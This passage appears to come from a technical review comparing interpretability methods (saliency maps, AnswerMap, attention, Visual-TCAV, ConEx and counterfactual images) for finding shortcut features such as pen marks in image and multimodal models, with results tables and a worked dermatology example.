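Unlike VCR, a saliency map doesn't need a list of words. Janizek and colleagues mention early work in which saliency maps showed that models for chest radiographs respond to hospital-specific markers. VCR can find such a marker only if a word on its list fits and CLIP recognises the marker. A saliency map also describes a single photograph, whereas VCR's score is an average over hundreds.

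They therefore suggest using saliency maps for localised features and VCR for features spread over an image. They also prefer saliency maps for concepts about position, on which VCR failed in the synthetic tests. But they compared VCR only with a correlational baseline, not with a saliency method.

A saliency map might not have passed those tests. If a model answers "positive" when an ellipse is on the left, the map will probably highlight the ellipse, but it would do the same if the model were responding to the ellipse's colour. The map shows where the evidence is, but not whether its location matters. To find out, the auditor would have to move the ellipse and see whether the answer changes.

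### Tests of maps on multimodal models

A saliency map can also highlight the wrong region. *AnswerMap* (2026) tests maps on Qwen3-VL-4B in two ways. It has the model point to a described object and measures how often a map ranks that point above a random one. It also greys out the 12.5% of the image with the highest map values and counts how many correct answers change. The questions are about text in images (TextVQA) and about objects and relations (GQA).

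| Map | Ranked the model's point higher | Answers changed, TextVQA | Answers changed, GQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnswerMap | 82% | 53.4% | 22.4% |
| Occlusion | 65% | 48.8% | 18.2% |
| Gradient-based relevancy | 66% | 36.8% | 17.1% |
| TAM | 69% | 33.2% | 8.8% |
| Attention, best layer | 38% | 18.8% | 3.0% |
| Random | 49% | 8.2% | 4.5% |

Attention did worse than a random map in the first test, since much of it goes to "sink" tokens unrelated to the question. But with Qwen3-VL-8B, the best attention layer reached 63%, so the result depends on the model.

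AnswerMap cuts the image into horizontal and vertical strips, shows each strip to the model separately and asks whether the described thing is in it. The value of a cell is the product of the "yes" probabilities for its row and column. AnswerMap needs only token probabilities, so, unlike VCR, it can also run on GPT-6-sol through an API. The first test favours AnswerMap because that test compares two ways of asking the model where something is. Occlusion, which greys out one cell at a time, came close to AnswerMap in the deletion test.

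A drawback of AnswerMap for an audit is that a strip shown alone reveals what is enough for a "yes", which may differ from what the model uses in the full photograph. AnswerMap can also highlight empty places. If two matching objects are in different rows and columns, it also highlights the cells where one object's row crosses the other's column.

In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) studied LLaVA-1.5, PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL and found almost no correlation (0.001) between how concentrated the attention was and whether the answer was correct. Masking the top 30% of patches still lowered accuracy by 8 to 11 percentage points, so the models needed some of the information there.

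Attention can be much more informative in a model with a component that selects image regions. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) masked the regions that such a component attended to most, and accuracy fell from 83.8% to 36.5%. Masking the same number of random regions reduced it only to 77.7%.

### Maps of concepts

Visual-TCAV combines the two approaches by showing where a network recognises a given concept. It computes a CAV as a difference in means and averages it over positions, which gives one weight $p_k$ per feature map. The concept map is then

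$$M_{ij} = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_k p_k A^k_{ij}\Big).$$

This is the Grad-CAM formula with weights from the concept instead of the output's gradient. To measure the concept's contribution to a class, the method computes $R^k_{ij}$, the contribution of each activation to the class score. It does this by integrating gradients along a path from all-zero activations to the real ones. With hats for rescaled values, the concept's contribution is

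$$a = \sum_{i,j} \hat{M}_{ij}\sum_k \hat{p}_k\,\hat{R}^k_{ij}.$$

For example, when a network mistook an ox for a dalmatian, "spotted" accounted for more than half of the dalmatian score.

De Santis and colleagues tested Visual-TCAV with a variant of the caption experiment. They trained five networks on images of cucumbers, taxis and zebras, with a tag (a lettered, coloured square) on 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the images. They then put the wrong tags on test images. The more a network depended on the tags, the more its accuracy fell, and Visual-TCAV's contributions followed this pattern. TCAV gave high scores to both tags and objects in all the networks trained with tags, because its scores don't depend on the sizes of the derivatives. This criticism applies less to VCR, which takes those sizes into account.

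One network had learned to ignore the "Z" tag and classify any image without a "T" or "C" tag as a zebra. Visual-TCAV correctly gave "Z" a contribution of almost zero, while Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients highlighted the whole image. Saliency maps can't highlight a missing tag because it has no pixels. Visual-TCAV can't show the effect of a missing tag either, because it keeps only positive contributions. A signed derivative could in principle show this effect by giving "T" a negative effect on "zebra".

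De Santis and colleagues also asked GPT-5 to judge from the explanations whether the object or the tag mattered more. It was right 98% of the time with Visual-TCAV, 72% with Grad-CAM and 66% with Integrated Gradients. The comparison is somewhat unfair because Visual-TCAV's output included a number for each concept. Also, the 72% for Grad-CAM treats "don't know" as wrong, and when GPT-5 gave a definite answer with Grad-CAM, it was right 84% of the time.

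Visual-TCAV needs example images for each concept. Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), in *ConEx*, automate this step. GPT-4o proposes visual attributes for each class, such as "yellow beak", and a segmentation model finds them in the images. ConEx keeps attributes that appear in at least 15% of the class's images and pass a test of how well the segments cover the object. It fits CAVs to the segments as differences in means, then multiplies each concept map by a relevance map for the class. Finally, it adds up the results, weighting concept $k$ by the relative fall in the class probability $p$ when its region is blacked out:

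$$w_k = \frac{p(x) - p(x \setminus k)}{p(x)}.$$

On ImageNet with a ResNet50, ConEx scored 59.1 in an insertion test (higher is better) and 8.5 in a deletion test (lower is better). Grad-CAM scored 54.8 and 12.7, and the best saliency method scored 58.0 and 9.5. ConEx had some advantage in the deletion test because its weights come from deleting regions. A study with 58 people compared ConEx with two other concept methods, but not with ordinary saliency maps. Participants matched a highlighted concept to the right one of five explanations 72% of the time with ConEx, compared with 58% and 34% with the other two methods.

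ConEx could easily miss a shortcut, because a language model asked to describe melanoma would probably mention irregular borders and uneven colour but not pen marks. Elisha and colleagues suggest that using meaningful concepts may reduce the influence of spurious correlations on explanations, but in an audit one wants to find those correlations.

Neither method can yet make such maps for LMMs, because both rely on the grid of a convolutional network. In a transformer, attention mixes information between patches, so the vector for one patch can contain evidence from elsewhere in the image.

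### Changing the image itself

Another approach is to have a generative model alter the photograph until the audited model's answer changes, then compare the two versions. The altered photograph, called a counterfactual image, tests a change to the input itself and needs no word list, but a person has to work out what changed. If ink and irregular borders usually occur together in the generator's training data, the generator may change both at once, and the auditor won't know which change affected the answer.

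Janizek and colleagues argue that counterfactual generators work poorly when large areas of an image have to change, as when a lesion moves from an arm to a face. These generators should be cycle-consistent, meaning that reversing the change recovers the original image. This is hard if almost every pixel has changed, and the generator may also alter the lesion itself. Janizek and colleagues didn't test a counterfactual generator, so this difficulty is expected but not measured.

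### One photograph, six methods

Consider a photograph of a harmless mole on a cheek, with a purple pen mark beside it. Suppose an LMM calls the mole malignant because of the mark's colour, even though the face lowers its score. If each method works as intended, an auditor could learn the following:

| Method | What the auditor could learn | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient map or Grad-CAM | The answer depends on the area with the mark | Whether colour or shape matters, and that the face lowers the score |
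| AnswerMap | Which strips, seen alone, make the LMM report a malignant lesion | Whether the LMM uses those areas when it sees the whole photograph |
| VCR | "Tattoo" raises the score and "neck" lowers it, on average over many photographs | Where the feature is, what "tattoo" stands for, and whether it decided this answer |
| Visual-TCAV, if someone adapted it to LMMs | Where the LMM recognises ink and how much this contributes to the answer | The role of any concept without example images |
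| Generated counterfactual | The score falls when the generator removes the purple colour | Whether other changes by the generator contributed, and probably the effect of the face |
| Removing the mark with an image editor | How much the mark changes this answer | The role of any feature the auditor hasn't thought to edit |
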